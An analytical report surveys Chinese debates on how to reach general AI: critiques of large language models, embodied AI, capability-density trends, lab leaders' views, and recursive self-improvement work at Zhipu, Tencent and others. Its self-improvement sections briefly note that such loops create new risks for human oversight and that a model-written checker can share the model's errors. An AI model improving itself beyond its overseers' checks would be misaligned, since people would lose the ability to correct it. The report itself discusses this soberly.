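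Hannas and colleagues think brain-inspired research could give China an advantage, and cite AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at Go. AlphaGo combined layered networks, modeled loosely on the brain's sensory system, with learning from reward. But large models also use layered networks, and developers train many of them with rewards. AlphaGo's success is evidence that borrowing a few ideas from the brain can work very well, but not that copying the brain more closely works better.

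### How far the critics reject large models

*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* concludes that an influential part of China's AI community wants other paths to general AI. The scientists it quotes differ considerably on how much of the large language model approach to keep.

| Scientist | Main complaint | Proposed path |
|---|---|---|
| Tang Jie, Tsinghua and Zhipu | Making models larger still helps but does not guarantee general AI | Large models with a body and ideas from the brain |
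| Zhang Yaqin, Tsinghua | Models waste computing power and do not truly understand the physical world | Large models combined with physical principles and structured knowledge |
| Huang Tiejun, founder of BAAI | Models learn from static data | Large models, embodiment and brain-inspired AI together |
| Xu Bo and Pu Muming, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Networks lack the brain's complexity | Large models with a body and more brain-like learning |
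| Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Models do not mirror the brain's structure | A platform of spiking networks |
| Zhu Songchun, BIGAI | Models lack a cognitive architecture and cannot reason about causes or mathematics | A different kind of agent, driven by values |

Only Zhu and Zeng start from something other than large models. The others would add to such models, and Tang has built several. Researchers in the United States also add image processing, memory and tools to language models, so calling these views "critiques" overstates the gap between the two countries.

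The CSET team also searched for papers by Chinese authors that mentioned both general AI and language models. They found 78, discarded 15 as off topic, and highlighted 24 that address the models' weaknesses. Several of those 24 are about improving language models, for example through cheaper training or better prompts, so the researchers behind them have not necessarily given up on the technology.

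### Counting failures before success

Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, tried to calculate how far language models were from working without supervision. Most of the team is at Tsinghua, and one member is apparently Zhang Bo. They measure intelligence by how many times a system fails before it finds the right answer. They call the test the Survival Game because they compare the system to a species that must solve a problem before all its members die.

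Both the average number of failures and the variance, or how widely the number differs from case to case, matter in this test. The paper defines three levels:

- **Limited:** the average and the variance are both infinite. The system is hardly better than one that tries every possible answer blindly.
- **Capable:** the average is finite but the variance is infinite. The system usually succeeds, but now and then it fails an enormous number of times.
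- **Autonomous:** both are finite. The system finds answers reliably enough to work alone.

The average number of failures can be infinite if very long runs of failure are not rare enough. Suppose the chance of exactly x failures is proportional to 1/x^α, a pattern called a power law. A larger α means that long runs of failure are rarer. The average is the sum of each x multiplied by its chance, so its terms are proportional to 1/x^(α−1), and it is finite only if α is greater than 2. The variance depends on a sum of terms proportional to 1/x^(α−2), so it is finite only if α is greater than 3.

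As a simplified example, suppose there are three systems whose number of failures before success is always a power of ten (1, 10, 100 and so on). System A fails once in 80 percent of cases, 10 times in 16 percent, 100 times in 3.2 percent, and so on. Each step has ten times as many failures and is a fifth as likely, so it adds twice as much to the average as the step before. The average is 12 if we count only cases with up to 1,000 failures and about 102 if we count cases with up to a million, and it keeps growing without end as we raise the limit.

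| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each tenfold increase in failures is | 5 times less likely | 50 times less likely | 500 times less likely |
| Equivalent α | about 1.7 | about 2.7 | about 3.7 |
| Average failures | infinite | about 1.2 | about 1.0 |
| Variance | infinite | infinite | about 0.2 |
| Level | Limited | Capable | Autonomous |

System B looks almost as good as system C on average, but nobody could safely leave it unsupervised. System A resembles the advanced image models in the study, whose α was about 1.7 or lower. Language models were also at the Limited level on almost everything, though they came close to Capable in coding and competition mathematics.

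Zhan and colleagues then looked at how α rose with size in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which had 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They extended the trend to an α of 3 and estimated that the Autonomous level would take about 10^18 parameters for mathematics, law and coding, and about 10^26 for general language. If developers started from a trillion parameters and doubled the number every 18 months, as Moore's Law suggests for chips, they would need about 30 years to reach the first figure and 70 to reach the second.

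The study extrapolates from Qwen models, the largest of which was 144 times the size of the smallest, to a model with 10^26 parameters, more than a thousand trillion times the size of the largest. Over that distance, small errors in the trend have huge effects. If α is 1.5 at 10^11 parameters and rises by 4.7 percent with each tenfold increase in size, it reaches 3 at about 10^26 parameters. If it rises by 6 percent instead, it reaches 3 at about 10^23, a thousandth of that size. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their straight line is an assumption. For some tasks the largest models already fell below it, which would make the true requirement even bigger.

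A more basic problem is how the team defined failure. For language, the team gave the model part of a human-written text and checked how highly it ranked the writer's next word. Each word ranked above that one counted as a failed attempt, even if the writer chose "large" and the model preferred "big". The team assumes that this measure rises with real failures but says it has not verified this.

The measure also produced the odd result that models could "hardly perform basic addition and subtraction" but did much better at competition mathematics. This is probably because the school problems required just a number as the answer, while the competition answers included the working. People might also do badly at arithmetic if they had to answer without any working.

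Events since early 2025 count against the 30-year estimate. By late 2026 AI systems were proving mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. According to Qian, MiniMax, a Chinese developer of large models, said in February 2026 that AI was generating 80 percent of its newly committed code. These models had far fewer than 10^18 parameters. They might still fall short of the Autonomous level, since a few disastrous cases can make the variance infinite. But in the paper, that level is the point at which a system can find solutions on its own, and systems began doing so in mathematics much sooner than estimated.

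The paper itself helps explain why. It notes that training by trial and reward is practical only when a model succeeds reasonably often, and cites DeepSeek's R1 model as evidence that coding and mathematics had just reached that point. Such training improves a model without making it larger, but the extrapolation accounted only for size.

### The embodied closed loop

Qian combines many of these ideas into what the article calls an "embodied closed loop". Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, described such a loop in an interview shortly before the company's stock-market listing. Developers build a "brain" that can handle language and images and make judgments about the physical world. They then give it hands and feet, and it uses a world model to predict what its actions will do. The results serve as a training signal to update the model, and the system tries again.

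A robot picking up a wet glass shows what each part contributes. The multimodal model recognizes the glass and interprets the instruction. The world model predicts that a light grip will hold. The body applies that grip, and the glass slips. The system learns from the gap between the prediction and the result to grip wet glass harder next time. A language model's training text may include the fact that wet glass is slippery, but text rarely records how hard to squeeze.

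Wu Yongming, the chief executive of Alibaba, also thinks that fixed data limits a model, because the data contains only what people have already expressed. Wu expects AI that works in the physical world to gather its own data, and eventually to improve its own training and design until it surpasses people. This is a form of recursive self-improvement, though Qian expects it to be much slower than the American version, in which AI speeds up AI research by writing code. A robot that needs ten seconds per attempt can make at most 8,640 attempts a day. Developers can partly overcome this limit with simulators and large groups of robots, and local governments have paid for training sites where hundreds of robots practice.

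Qian combined other people's ideas into the loop, and few of those people believe all of it. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, calls embodiment crucial but thinks large models will remain the foundation. Zhipu itself treats coding agents as central and has only begun to invest in physical AI.

Qian suggests that a shortage of chips makes such theories attractive in China. Chinese laboratories are at a lasting disadvantage if general AI depends mainly on computing power, but China's factories become an advantage if it depends on robots and data from the physical world. The shortage may help explain why the theories have become popular, but not where they came from, because Zhang Bo was working on embodied AI in the 1980s and Zhu was comparing statistical models to parrots in 2017, years before the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Embodied AI would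 also not fully free China from the shortage, because training world models and running simulators takes chips too. Qian adds that American companies, which have plenty of chips, have just as much incentive to believe that general AI depends mainly on computing power.

### Reasoning without a body

Supporters of large models can reply that the critics have already been wrong about reasoning. Zhu said that language models lacked mathematical reasoning, and in January 2025 Hannas and colleagues wrote that new techniques had improved the models' reasoning without giving them a real "reasoning engine". AI systems have since proved open conjectures, so either they acquired such an engine or they did not need one. The complaints about cost, invented facts and forgetting are harder to dismiss, because a model can prove theorems and still have all three faults.

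This progress supports part of Zhang Bo's theory. Models became much better at mathematics and coding when they could try something, check the result and learn from it, though they did not need a physical body to do so. This interaction with a virtual world is Zhang's second stage, and it goes well beyond predicting human text.

*Brain in a Vat* (2023), a BIGAI paper that Zhu co-wrote, makes a more philosophical objection. It uses the philosopher Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a brain that a computer feeds with false experiences. When such a brain uses the word "vat", it does not refer to a real vat, because it has never had contact with one. *Brain in a Vat* argues that a language model's words are similarly cut off from the world and that readers supply the meaning. Even if that is right, it sets no clear limit on what a model can do, since the validity of a proof about prime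 numbers, for example, does not depend on its author's contact with physical objects.

The critics' best reply is that physical skill has lagged far behind reasoning. *TongSIM* (2025) introduces a simulator from the same research program, with 115 indoor scenes and large city environments. Agents tested in it did well at some tasks but struggled badly with long plans, complicated spatial reasoning and social norms. BIGAI's first leaderboard shows the same weakness, with high scores for choosing gifts and very low ones for jigsaws.

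Those results are for models from 2025 and earlier. By late 2026, general-purpose language models could control simulated robots with some success but still failed often. Some of the low scores may also reflect the test setup, since the 2026 study tested models that had not been trained for its tasks and used added software to turn their written decisions into movements.

How much physical skill matters depends partly on how general AI is defined. A system that could do most office and scientific work but could not tidy a room would count as AGI under many definitions based on cognitive tasks, though it would fail Zhu's test. It would also leave the Chinese government with a practical problem if Qian is right that officials who fund embodied AI mostly hope to make up for a shrinking workforce.

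## Scientists and labs who start from large models

Unlike Zhu and Zeng, China's leading model companies treat a large model as the base of general AI and expect to add whatever else it needs. They based their argument on size in 2021 and on efficiency a few years later, and by late 2026 they were talking about models that help build their successors. Tang Jie, of Tsinghua and Zhipu, has made each of these arguments in turn.

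### WuDao and the case for size

BAAI announced WuDao 2.0 (悟道, roughly "enlightenment") in June 2021. The model handled both text and images and had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Tang led the project.

The comparison with GPT-3 made WuDao look more capable than it was, because WuDao was a "mixture of experts". Such a network contains many smaller networks, and a router sends each piece of text to only a few of them. Most of the parameters are unused at any moment, so the model takes far less computing to train than an ordinary network of the same size, but is usually less capable.

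Zhang Hongjiang, then BAAI's chairman, said at the launch that big models and big computers were the way to AGI. In 2020 OpenAI researchers had found that a language model's errors in predicting text fell smoothly as they added parameters, data and computing power. GPT-3 could translate and answer questions without special training for either. If errors kept falling and models kept gaining abilities, a big enough model might do almost anything. But researchers can't tell from a smooth fall in prediction error which abilities will appear, or whether they will add up to general AI.

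Zhang also compared WuDao to a power plant. One institution would bear the enormous cost of training the model, and many others would use it for their own applications, as factories draw power from the grid. This argument doesn't depend on the first one, because a large model with enough users could pay for itself without ever leading to AGI.

WuDao never became a widely used product, and evidence soon emerged against measuring progress by parameter count. In 2022 DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla outperformed its 280-billion-parameter Gopher because Chinchilla had trained on more than four times as much text. WuDao's researchers had more lasting influence than the model. Besides Tang, they included Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, and Liu Zhiyuan, who co-founded ModelBest, which specializes in small models.

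### General and expert ability in one system

Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, thinks that making models broader is a slow way to reach general AI, and calls the alternative 通专融合, the fusion of generalist and specialist. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (Zhang, Qi and Zhou, 2024) defines a "specialized generalist" as an AI that surpasses human experts in at least one specialized task and keeps its general abilities. This definition excludes AlphaGo, which can only play Go, and the chatbots of 2024, which could discuss almost anything but rarely beat an expert.

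The paper divides the route into three stages by how well a system has mastered professional skills and how general it is. It proposes combining what psychologists call System 1 thinking, which is fast and intuitive, with System 2 thinking, which is slow and deliberate. The route has commercial appeal because a system that outperforms specialists in one valuable field can earn money long before it can do everything.

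The requirement of "at least one task" is easy to meet, and general-purpose models have now met it by proving open mathematical conjectures. The definition is therefore little help in judging how far away AGI is, because a model can be superhuman in one field and mediocre in many others. According to Qian, Zhou expects AI in the last stage to learn actively from the world through a physical presence.

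Qian also thinks the Five-Year Plan's sentence on general-purpose and industry-specific models "exactly mirrored" Zhou's idea, but the match is not exact. Zhou wants both kinds of ability in one system, while the plan asks for two kinds of model to develop in step. A ministry could carry out the plan by supporting a chatbot and a separate model for steel mills.

Andrew Yao believes large models will remain the foundation, even for embodied AI, which is the plainest statement of the large-model position by a senior Chinese scientist. In his view, the body is an extension of the model. Much of Chinese robotics already works this way. Alibaba and Ant Group have both released models meant to serve as a robot's "brain", and Ant describes its own as a step toward AGI. This practice is good evidence that large models are a convenient place to start. But engineers naturally build on the best component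 they have, so it doesn't show whether large models will still be at the center of a truly general system.

### The Densing Law

Parameter count is a poor guide to a model's ability, so a team that includes Liu and is linked to Tsinghua and ModelBest proposed measuring ability per parameter. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao et al., 2024) calls this capability density. The team measured it in three steps.

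1. They trained a family of small reference models and worked out how scores on standard tests rise with size.
2. For any other model, they calculated how many parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. This is the model's effective size.
3. They divided the effective size by the actual size.

In symbols, ρ = N_effective / N_actual. A model with 4 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 8 billion has a density of 2.

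The team then plotted the logarithm of density against time for the densest open models available at each date since early 2023. The points lay close to a straight line, ln ρ_max = At + B, so density was growing exponentially. The slope A was about 0.007 per day, which gives a doubling time (ln 2 / A) of a little over three months.

For a fixed level of performance, the size a model needs halves each time density doubles. Suppose the best model at some level has 70 billion parameters today, and density doubles every 3.3 months. A year contains about 3.6 doublings, which multiply density by about 12.4, so a model with 5.6 billion parameters should then do as well. At two bytes per parameter, the memory it needs falls from 140 gigabytes to about 11, which many personal computers can supply. Small errors in the doubling time matter more as the forecast gets longer:

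| Doubling time | Size needed after one year | Size needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 months | 4.4 billion | 0.27 billion |
| 3.3 months | 5.6 billion | 0.45 billion |
| 3.5 months | 6.5 billion | 0.60 billion |

The trend can't last indefinitely. After five years, the same arithmetic would give a model with about 240,000 parameters, far too few to store the knowledge in a 70-billion-parameter model. Density also depends on which tests are used, and a developer can raise it by training a small model on questions like those in the tests.

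The law describes how efficiently developers can match a score that someone has already achieved. It doesn't predict the best performance any model can reach. Small models often improve by learning from the outputs of larger ones, so rising density may partly depend on other companies continuing to build large models. The law also doesn't favor China in particular, because an American lab with ten times the computing power can use the same techniques.

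In November 2026, a developer on Reddit asked Tencent's Hunyuan team, which develops the company's main models, why its models had stayed at around 700 billion parameters while ByteDance and Moonshot were moving toward 3 or even 5 trillion. Dong Daoli (2026), in *姚顺雨在混元的取舍* ("Yao Shunyu's Trade-offs at Hunyuan"), reports that the team said smaller models were cheaper and more instructive to build, then promised that the next one would be significantly bigger.

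Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and the leader of its Hunyuan team, has a personal reason to believe that model size matters. As a doctoral student, Yao proposed ReAct, a method that has a language model alternate between reasoning and taking actions. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on ReAct examples went so badly that Yao began to doubt the idea, and only later suspected that the model had been too small. The Hunyuan team now tests new designs at several model sizes to see whether their advantage grows or disappears as the models get larger.

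Dong doubts that outsiders can tell whether Hunyuan is modest in size by choice or because chips are scarce. On November 18, Tencent's managers said that newly tightened limits on advanced computing would affect model training across China and might delay the next Hunyuan model.

### DeepSeek's three bets

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company bet on three routes to AGI: mathematics and code, multimodality, and natural language. He told the Chinese business outlet 暗涌 (Waves) that mathematics and code are a natural testing ground for AGI because, like Go, they are closed systems in which a machine can check its answers. He also considered multimodality necessary because AGI would have to learn from the real world. Qian finds no clear sign that DeepSeek is interested in giving AI a body.

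Mathematics and code have been the most productive of the three so far, for DeepSeek and the rest of the industry. It is less clear whether skill in checkable subjects carries over to less checkable ones. Automatic tests can check a program, but they cannot determine whether a company should enter a new market.

DeepSeek's aims are a poor guide to those of other Chinese companies. In Afra Wang's *Topology of "China AI"*, an engineer at a large Chinese technology company, identified only as H, sets DeepSeek apart from the rest. H says investors thought its breakthrough had shown them what direction to take, but later decided that nobody could repeat it. H places DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, in a small new group of founders who pursue a technical mission, whereas most Chinese founders, like most American ones, look for market opportunities.

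### The AGI-Next summit

Four prominent figures in Chinese AI discussed the route to AGI on January 10, 2026, at a summit organized by a Tsinghua laboratory. Geopolitechs published the transcript as *A Conversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. Tang spoke shortly after Zhipu's stock-market listing, Yao Shunyu had recently moved from OpenAI to Tencent, and Lin Junyang was leading Alibaba's Qwen team. The fourth, Yang Qiang, is an academic who pioneered federated learning, in which organizations train a model together without sharing their raw data.

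Tang no longer based arguments on size. Tang said that adding data and computing power still helped, but that a laboratory spending one or two billion dollars on a tiny improvement should do something else. Tang proposed judging research by "intelligence efficiency", the gain in intelligence for each unit of resources. This resembles Xiao and colleagues' capability density, but divides by the whole investment instead of the number of parameters. Tang gave no way to measure the gain. At the start of 2025, Zhipu had decided that chatbots would not solve enough real problems and had put all its effort into coding.

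The speakers mostly agreed that the next big method would be self-learning, but they meant different things by it. Yao Shunyu's examples were a chatbot that adapts to its user, a coding agent that learns a company's software, and a system that explores science like a doctoral student. Yao thought the change had already begun and would be gradual, but saw imagination as the bottleneck, because researchers had not yet decided what a self-learning system should be able to do. Lin wanted agents that act on prompts from their surroundings without waiting for a person, and worried more about AI taking harmful actions than about it saying harmful things.

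Yang described four stages in the development of agents, defined by whether people or the AI set the goal and make the plan. People do both at the first stage, where Yang thought most agents still were, and the AI does both by the last. Yang also warned that errors multiply when agents work in a chain. If each of 20 steps is right 95 percent of the time and nobody corrects the mistakes, the whole chain succeeds about 36 percent of the time. Yang suggested, less convincingly, that Gödel's incompleteness theorem may make it impossible to eliminate invented facts. The theorem limits what certain formal systems can prove, and a model can avoid many false statements by looking things up.

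The moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin said 20 percent and called that optimistic. Lin said American laboratories could devote huge amounts of computing power to research, while serving customers used up most of Alibaba's. Lin hoped that scarcity would force Chinese teams to design algorithms and hardware together, but recalled a missed chance to do so. In 2021 Alibaba's chip designers asked what kind of model they should plan for three years later, and Lin didn't dare to answer, though it turned out to be the kind they already had.

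Yao Shunyu thought China was highly likely to lead in AI, because Chinese companies had caught up quickly in electric cars and other manufacturing once someone had shown how. But Yao also thought OpenAI was the most likely source of the next big method, and said China had too few people willing to bet on unproven ideas. These views are easier to reconcile if leading means making and selling the best version of a known technology than if it means reaching AGI first. Tang warned that the gap between Chinese and American models "may not have narrowed" despite the excitement over Chinese open-source releases.

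These estimates are more believable than most company statements because executives rarely gain by telling an audience that they are behind. But the speakers did have something to ask for. Tang wanted the government to improve conditions for innovation, and the moderator closed by appealing for more computing power and patience for young researchers.

### What counts as self-improvement

Chinese companies now apply the term recursive self-improvement, or RSI, to many kinds of automation. In *递归自我改进：AI 已经走到了哪一步？* ("Recursive Self-Improvement: How Far Has AI Come?"), published on the business site Huxiu, Wang Lingyi (2026) keeps to the strict definition, which requires the improved version to carry out the next round of improvement. A model that gets a better answer by thinking longer doesn't qualify, because it is the same model afterward. Wang concludes that no laboratory had completed the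 full loop by late November 2026.

Shanghai Innovation Institute (SII), a state-backed laboratory, reported one of the earlier Chinese results. According to Qian, SII said in September 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural-network architectures in two days. This appears to be the work in Liu, Nan and colleagues' *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025), which reports 106 successful designs from 1,773 experiments. AI agents proposed the designs, wrote the code, trained small models and used the results to choose what to try next.

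All 106 designs were variations on linear attention, which saves computing by not comparing every word in a text with every other word. The agents had automated a real part of AI research, but they had not improved themselves, because the models running them did not use the new designs. SII's wider system comes closer to self-improvement, because it records how agents use tools and uses those records in training.

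MiniMax's statement that AI was generating 80 percent of its new code is weaker evidence. If programmers spend 40 percent of a project writing code and AI cuts that time to zero, the project finishes only about 1.7 times as fast, and less if people have to check the code. Wang reports that AI writes more than 75 percent of Google's production code, but only 11.9 percent of code changes there involve little human interaction.

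### Zhipu and Tencent

In September 2026 Tang announced that Zhipu had created the smallest loop of self-improvement. The company had moved its GLM-5.3-Flash model onto a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips. With help from an agent powered by GLM-5.3, it raised the system's throughput to 3.2 times the starting level within two weeks. Tang added that full recursive self-improvement was still far off.

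Software for these chips was immature, and the documentation was often so poor that engineers had to guess. Tang explained in AI普瑞斯's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) ("Tang Jie Posts: Zhipu Has Achieved the Smallest Loop of RSI") that the agent usually got stuck because it couldn't identify why performance had dropped, and rarely because it couldn't write code. A test of the whole system took hours and showed only that something was wrong. Zhipu's engineers therefore built quick, narrow checks that showed the agent whether a calculation was correct, where the time was going, and which option worked best under which conditions.

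With these checks, the agent found that two operations meant to run at the same time never did, because one piece of code failed to release a lock. Fixing this cut the overhead for moving data from more than 30 percent to less than 1 percent. Another piece of code did the same calculation four times, and rewriting it made that part run 1.71 times as fast.

Yicai reports that the agent did most of the work, but 爱范儿's *刚刚，智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM* (2026) ("Zhipu Releases Its First RSI Result: 100,000 Chinese Chips, GLM Building GLM") describes it as analyzing bottlenecks, proposing fixes and making some of the code changes. People still set the goals, built the checks and reviewed every high-risk change.

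The threefold gain is also unlikely to happen again. It was measured from the model's first run on unfamiliar chips, and the finished system came close to the efficiency of mainstream Nvidia hardware, so much of the work was catching up with what engineers had already achieved elsewhere. The work made GLM cheaper to run but no smarter, although Tang plans to train its successor on the tasks the agent completed.

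Zhipu has a larger plan for RSI, to which it has committed 60 percent of the 33.5 billion yuan it raised that month. It wants each GLM to help produce training data, practice tasks and better infrastructure for the next. Agents would attempt the practice tasks, write programs to check the answers, and confirm that each task is solvable. However, a model that misunderstands a task may write a checker with the same misunderstanding. Zhipu intends to keep some human spot checks, at least for the training data. By November, according to jacquesthibs, the company wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". Tang also called RSI a critical pathway to AGI and warned that it would create new risks for human oversight, as Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*.

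At Tencent, Yao Shunyu called RSI "a very plain idea" that month. The company had published an experiment in October that meets more of the strict definition than Zhipu's does. 字母榜's *用阿里当基座，腾讯混元实现了“小RSI”* (2026) ("With Alibaba's Model as the Base, Tencent Hunyuan Achieves a 'Small RSI'") describes how the method, Terminal-RSI, trains a model to work at a computer's command line:

1. The model attempts many tasks, and the system keeps only the attempts that pass every check.
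2. The model turns each success into a set of instructions.
3. A separate agent makes sure that the instructions do not leak the answer.
4. The model follows the instructions in a fresh environment and has to pass again.

The team trained a 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen on successful runs, refined it further, and repeated the whole cycle once. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a demanding test, rose from 0 to 19.84 percent, level with GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

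The improvement carried over, and the improved model took part in the second round, so this was a real but small loop. But people designed the loop, and the model did not get better at designing loops. Two rounds are also too few to show whether the gains grow or shrink. The researchers acknowledge that they tried only one model, evaluated it three times, and did not repeat the training with different random starting points.

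ModelBest has a narrower result. In November the columnist 胡说成理 reported in *中国人造出了那台“造AI的光刻机”吗？* (2026) ("Have the Chinese Built the 'Lithography Machine for Making AI'?") that the company's agent had written a version of a core DeepSeek routine that ran 9.8 percent faster than the original, which the agent had not seen. If that routine takes up a third of a model's running time, the whole model runs about 3 percent faster.

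雷峰网's *一天造300万个沙盒，10万张卡自己写系统* (2026) ("Three Million Sandboxes a Day, 100,000 Chips Writing Their Own System") concludes that no Chinese developer dares to touch the model's own parameters, but that all of them are improving the systems used to build AI. That describes Zhipu and ModelBest well. Terminal-RSI changes the parameters, but through ordinary training rather than by having the model edit them directly.

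Self-improvement is unlikely to make up for Chinese laboratories' shortage of chips. Wang cites research in which checking proposed improvements accounted for 75 to 94 percent of the cost, and a laboratory with more computing power can check more ideas.

### Whether the labs avoid the term

Qian argued in 2026 that Chinese laboratories were pursuing recursive self-improvement (RSI) without naming it. Neither SII nor MiniMax used the term or its Chinese equivalent, 递归自我改进. SII wrote of a "self-evolving closed loop" and linked its research to the AI+ targets. Qian didn't think the laboratories were hiding anything, since automating code is useful whatever a company believes about AGI.

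The claim was reasonable for the companies Qian examined, but others were already discussing the idea under another name. In March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, told policymakers and investors that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, described Chinese companies as only beginning to raise the subject in June. By September the English abbreviation, RSI, was widely used. Researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published a five-stage plan titled "The Last AI Built by Humans: Toward Genuine Recursive Self-Improvement", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026).

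In early 2026, foreign observers searching for the term "RSI" would have missed real research that didn't use it. By November, they would also have found faster chip software and routine automation under that name. Qian's advice to look at what the systems can do therefore still holds, though the claim about naming is out of date.

### AGI without superintelligence

jacquesthibs's impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not superintelligence fits much of what their leaders say. Tang treats AGI as the destination of self-improvement. 钛媒体's *姚顺雨：需要建立长期AGI组织 ，腾讯AI下半场主攻三方向* (2026) ("Yao Shunyu: A Long-Term AGI Organization Is Needed") reports that Yao Shunyu's main hope in June was to build a lasting AGI organization in China, which would improve basic training, turn it into products and look for new research methods.

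There are clear exceptions. Alibaba's chief executive has published a road map to superintelligence, and Liu, Nan and colleagues presented their architecture search as the first demonstration of "artificial superintelligence for AI research". In August Yicai Global told business readers in *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?* (2026) that the world's leading laboratories were turning from AGI to superintelligence, though many obstacles remained.

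Silence about superintelligence is also weak evidence of disbelief in it. A company that expects each model to build a better one needs a reason to think the process will stop near the human level, and neither Tang nor Yao Shunyu has offered one. Several Chinese lab leaders do seem to doubt that there will be a sudden takeoff. Yao Shunyu expected self-learning to arrive gradually, and Lin said that technical progress is linear and only looks exponential to the public. People who hold that view could still expect AI to surpass human ability eventually, but they would expect more time to notice and correct problems.

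## Publication counts, surveys and studies of everyday use

Foreign observers mostly quote a few founders and senior scientists, who may not think like the thousands of other people working on AI in China. Some researchers have studied wider groups by counting scientific papers, running surveys, or examining what hobbyists and journalists write. Their conclusions seem to conflict. CSET's analysts saw a serious national effort toward general AI, while Qian found that users of the popular Chinese site "Way to AGI" hardly discussed AGI.

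### Counting organizations and papers

In 2022 Hannas and colleagues profiled about 30 Chinese organizations that worked on mainstream machine learning, brain-inspired AI or brain-computer interfaces. They chose organizations for their standing, achievements, published research and declared aims. Because a declared interest in general AI was one reason for including an organization, the list is a useful directory but can't show how common that interest is.

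Their results also depended on what they counted as a sign of AGI research. In 2021 they checked whether Xiamen University had resumed such research after an "artificial brain" project ended there in 2011. Some signs were direct, such as papers that used the term AGI. Others were indirect. The university's AI institute studied machine vision and pattern recognition, and its researchers had written 93 papers with Tencent. Many large computer science departments would show indirect signs like these. The team found no major AGI program but still concluded that the university was moving back toward AGI research.

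A larger CSET study followed in 2023, by Hannas, Chang, the neuroscientist Max Riesenhuber and the data scientist Daniel Chou. They took the State Council's 2017 plan as an announcement that China intended to build AGI, which is a disputed reading, and looked for research to match it in papers from 2018 to 2022. They assembled their collection in five steps:

1. They listed abilities that AI lacked or had only in part, and sorted them into 12 categories. These included memory, reasoning, self-awareness, embodiment and brain-like chips.
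2. They searched academic databases for Chinese and English terms in each category, which produced about 500 documents.
3. They scored the relevant papers. A paper got two points if an expert thought it significant, and one point each for a leading journal, national funding, many citations and many downloads. About a third of the papers scored three or more.
4. They looked for other work by the authors of those high-scoring papers and found about 130 more.
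5. They added papers by well-known scientists, from institutes' websites and from international conferences, and removed those that were off topic.

This left 850 papers with more than 2,000 authors. Every category had papers, and another group of 61 discussed AGI as a goal without tackling any particular problem. The team concluded that China's claims to be working toward general AI are genuine.

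The papers are better evidence of ability than of intent. A scientist who gives a robot a better memory may want to build AGI, or may only want the robot to find its way around a warehouse. Researchers may work on brain-like chips to save electricity. The team described the research as leading to AGI "by design or default", and research can lead there by default without anyone intending to build it. The team's collection also included some of the more advanced papers on recognizing faces and emotions, which are useful for surveillance.

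A paper is better evidence of intent to build general AI if its authors state that aim or work at an institute founded to pursue it. The 61 papers on AGI itself and the 39 from BIGAI come closest to meeting this standard.

The total of 850 is also hard to interpret without a comparison. The team discarded thousands of papers on self-driving cars, drones, teaching and other applications, so the total doesn't show what share of Chinese AI research is about general AI. The team also didn't count American papers the same way, and such a count would surely have found a great many. In an earlier study, CSET collected 352 Chinese papers on similar topics, with an average publication date of 2016. Much of this research therefore began before the 2017 plan and can't have been a response to it.

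According to the team, five Beijing institutions accounted for 587 papers, or 70 percent of the collection. That figure is probably too high, because it is the sum of the institutions' separate totals, which counts a paper twice if its authors came from two of them. The team also supported its conclusion by noting that scientists from its earlier research reappeared. But it had searched for some of those scientists by name, so their reappearance is not independent evidence.

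The team acknowledged that nobody else could reproduce its selection, because it relied on expert judgment. The study did not focus on language models, and the period it covered ended just as ChatGPT appeared. It is therefore a good guide to who was working on reasoning, memory and brain-inspired AI in those years, but it covers the companies that now lead Chinese AI poorly.

### When researchers expect human-level AI

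Surveys measure people's beliefs directly instead of inferring them from research topics. The best-known evidence that Chinese researchers expect AGI early comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017). In 2016 they contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

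Respondents estimated either the chance of this by certain years or the year when the chance would reach certain levels. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The overall forecast gave a 50 percent chance within 45 years. The same figure was 30 years for people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates and 74 for those who had studied in North America. The two largest national groups differed by a similar amount, with 28 years for China and 76 for the United States.

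Differences in experience do not seem to explain the gap. After adjusting for gender, citations, seniority and the form of the question, the team found that people educated in North America expected to wait nearly three times as long as those educated in Asia. But the Asian figure probably comes from only about 80 people, since about 260 answered the question and 30 percent of respondents had studied in Asia. Many of them were also working abroad when surveyed, so their answers may not reflect opinion inside Chinese laboratories.

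The wording of the question affected forecasts even more than the respondent's region did. The team asked some people when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, which is almost the same as asking about every task. The Asian forecast was 104 years with this wording instead of 30, and the North American one was 169 instead of 74. Asian respondents also thought it would take 109 years to automate the job of AI researcher, although a machine that beats people at every task could do that job too. These inconsistencies make the 30-year forecast weak evidence of a firm belief.

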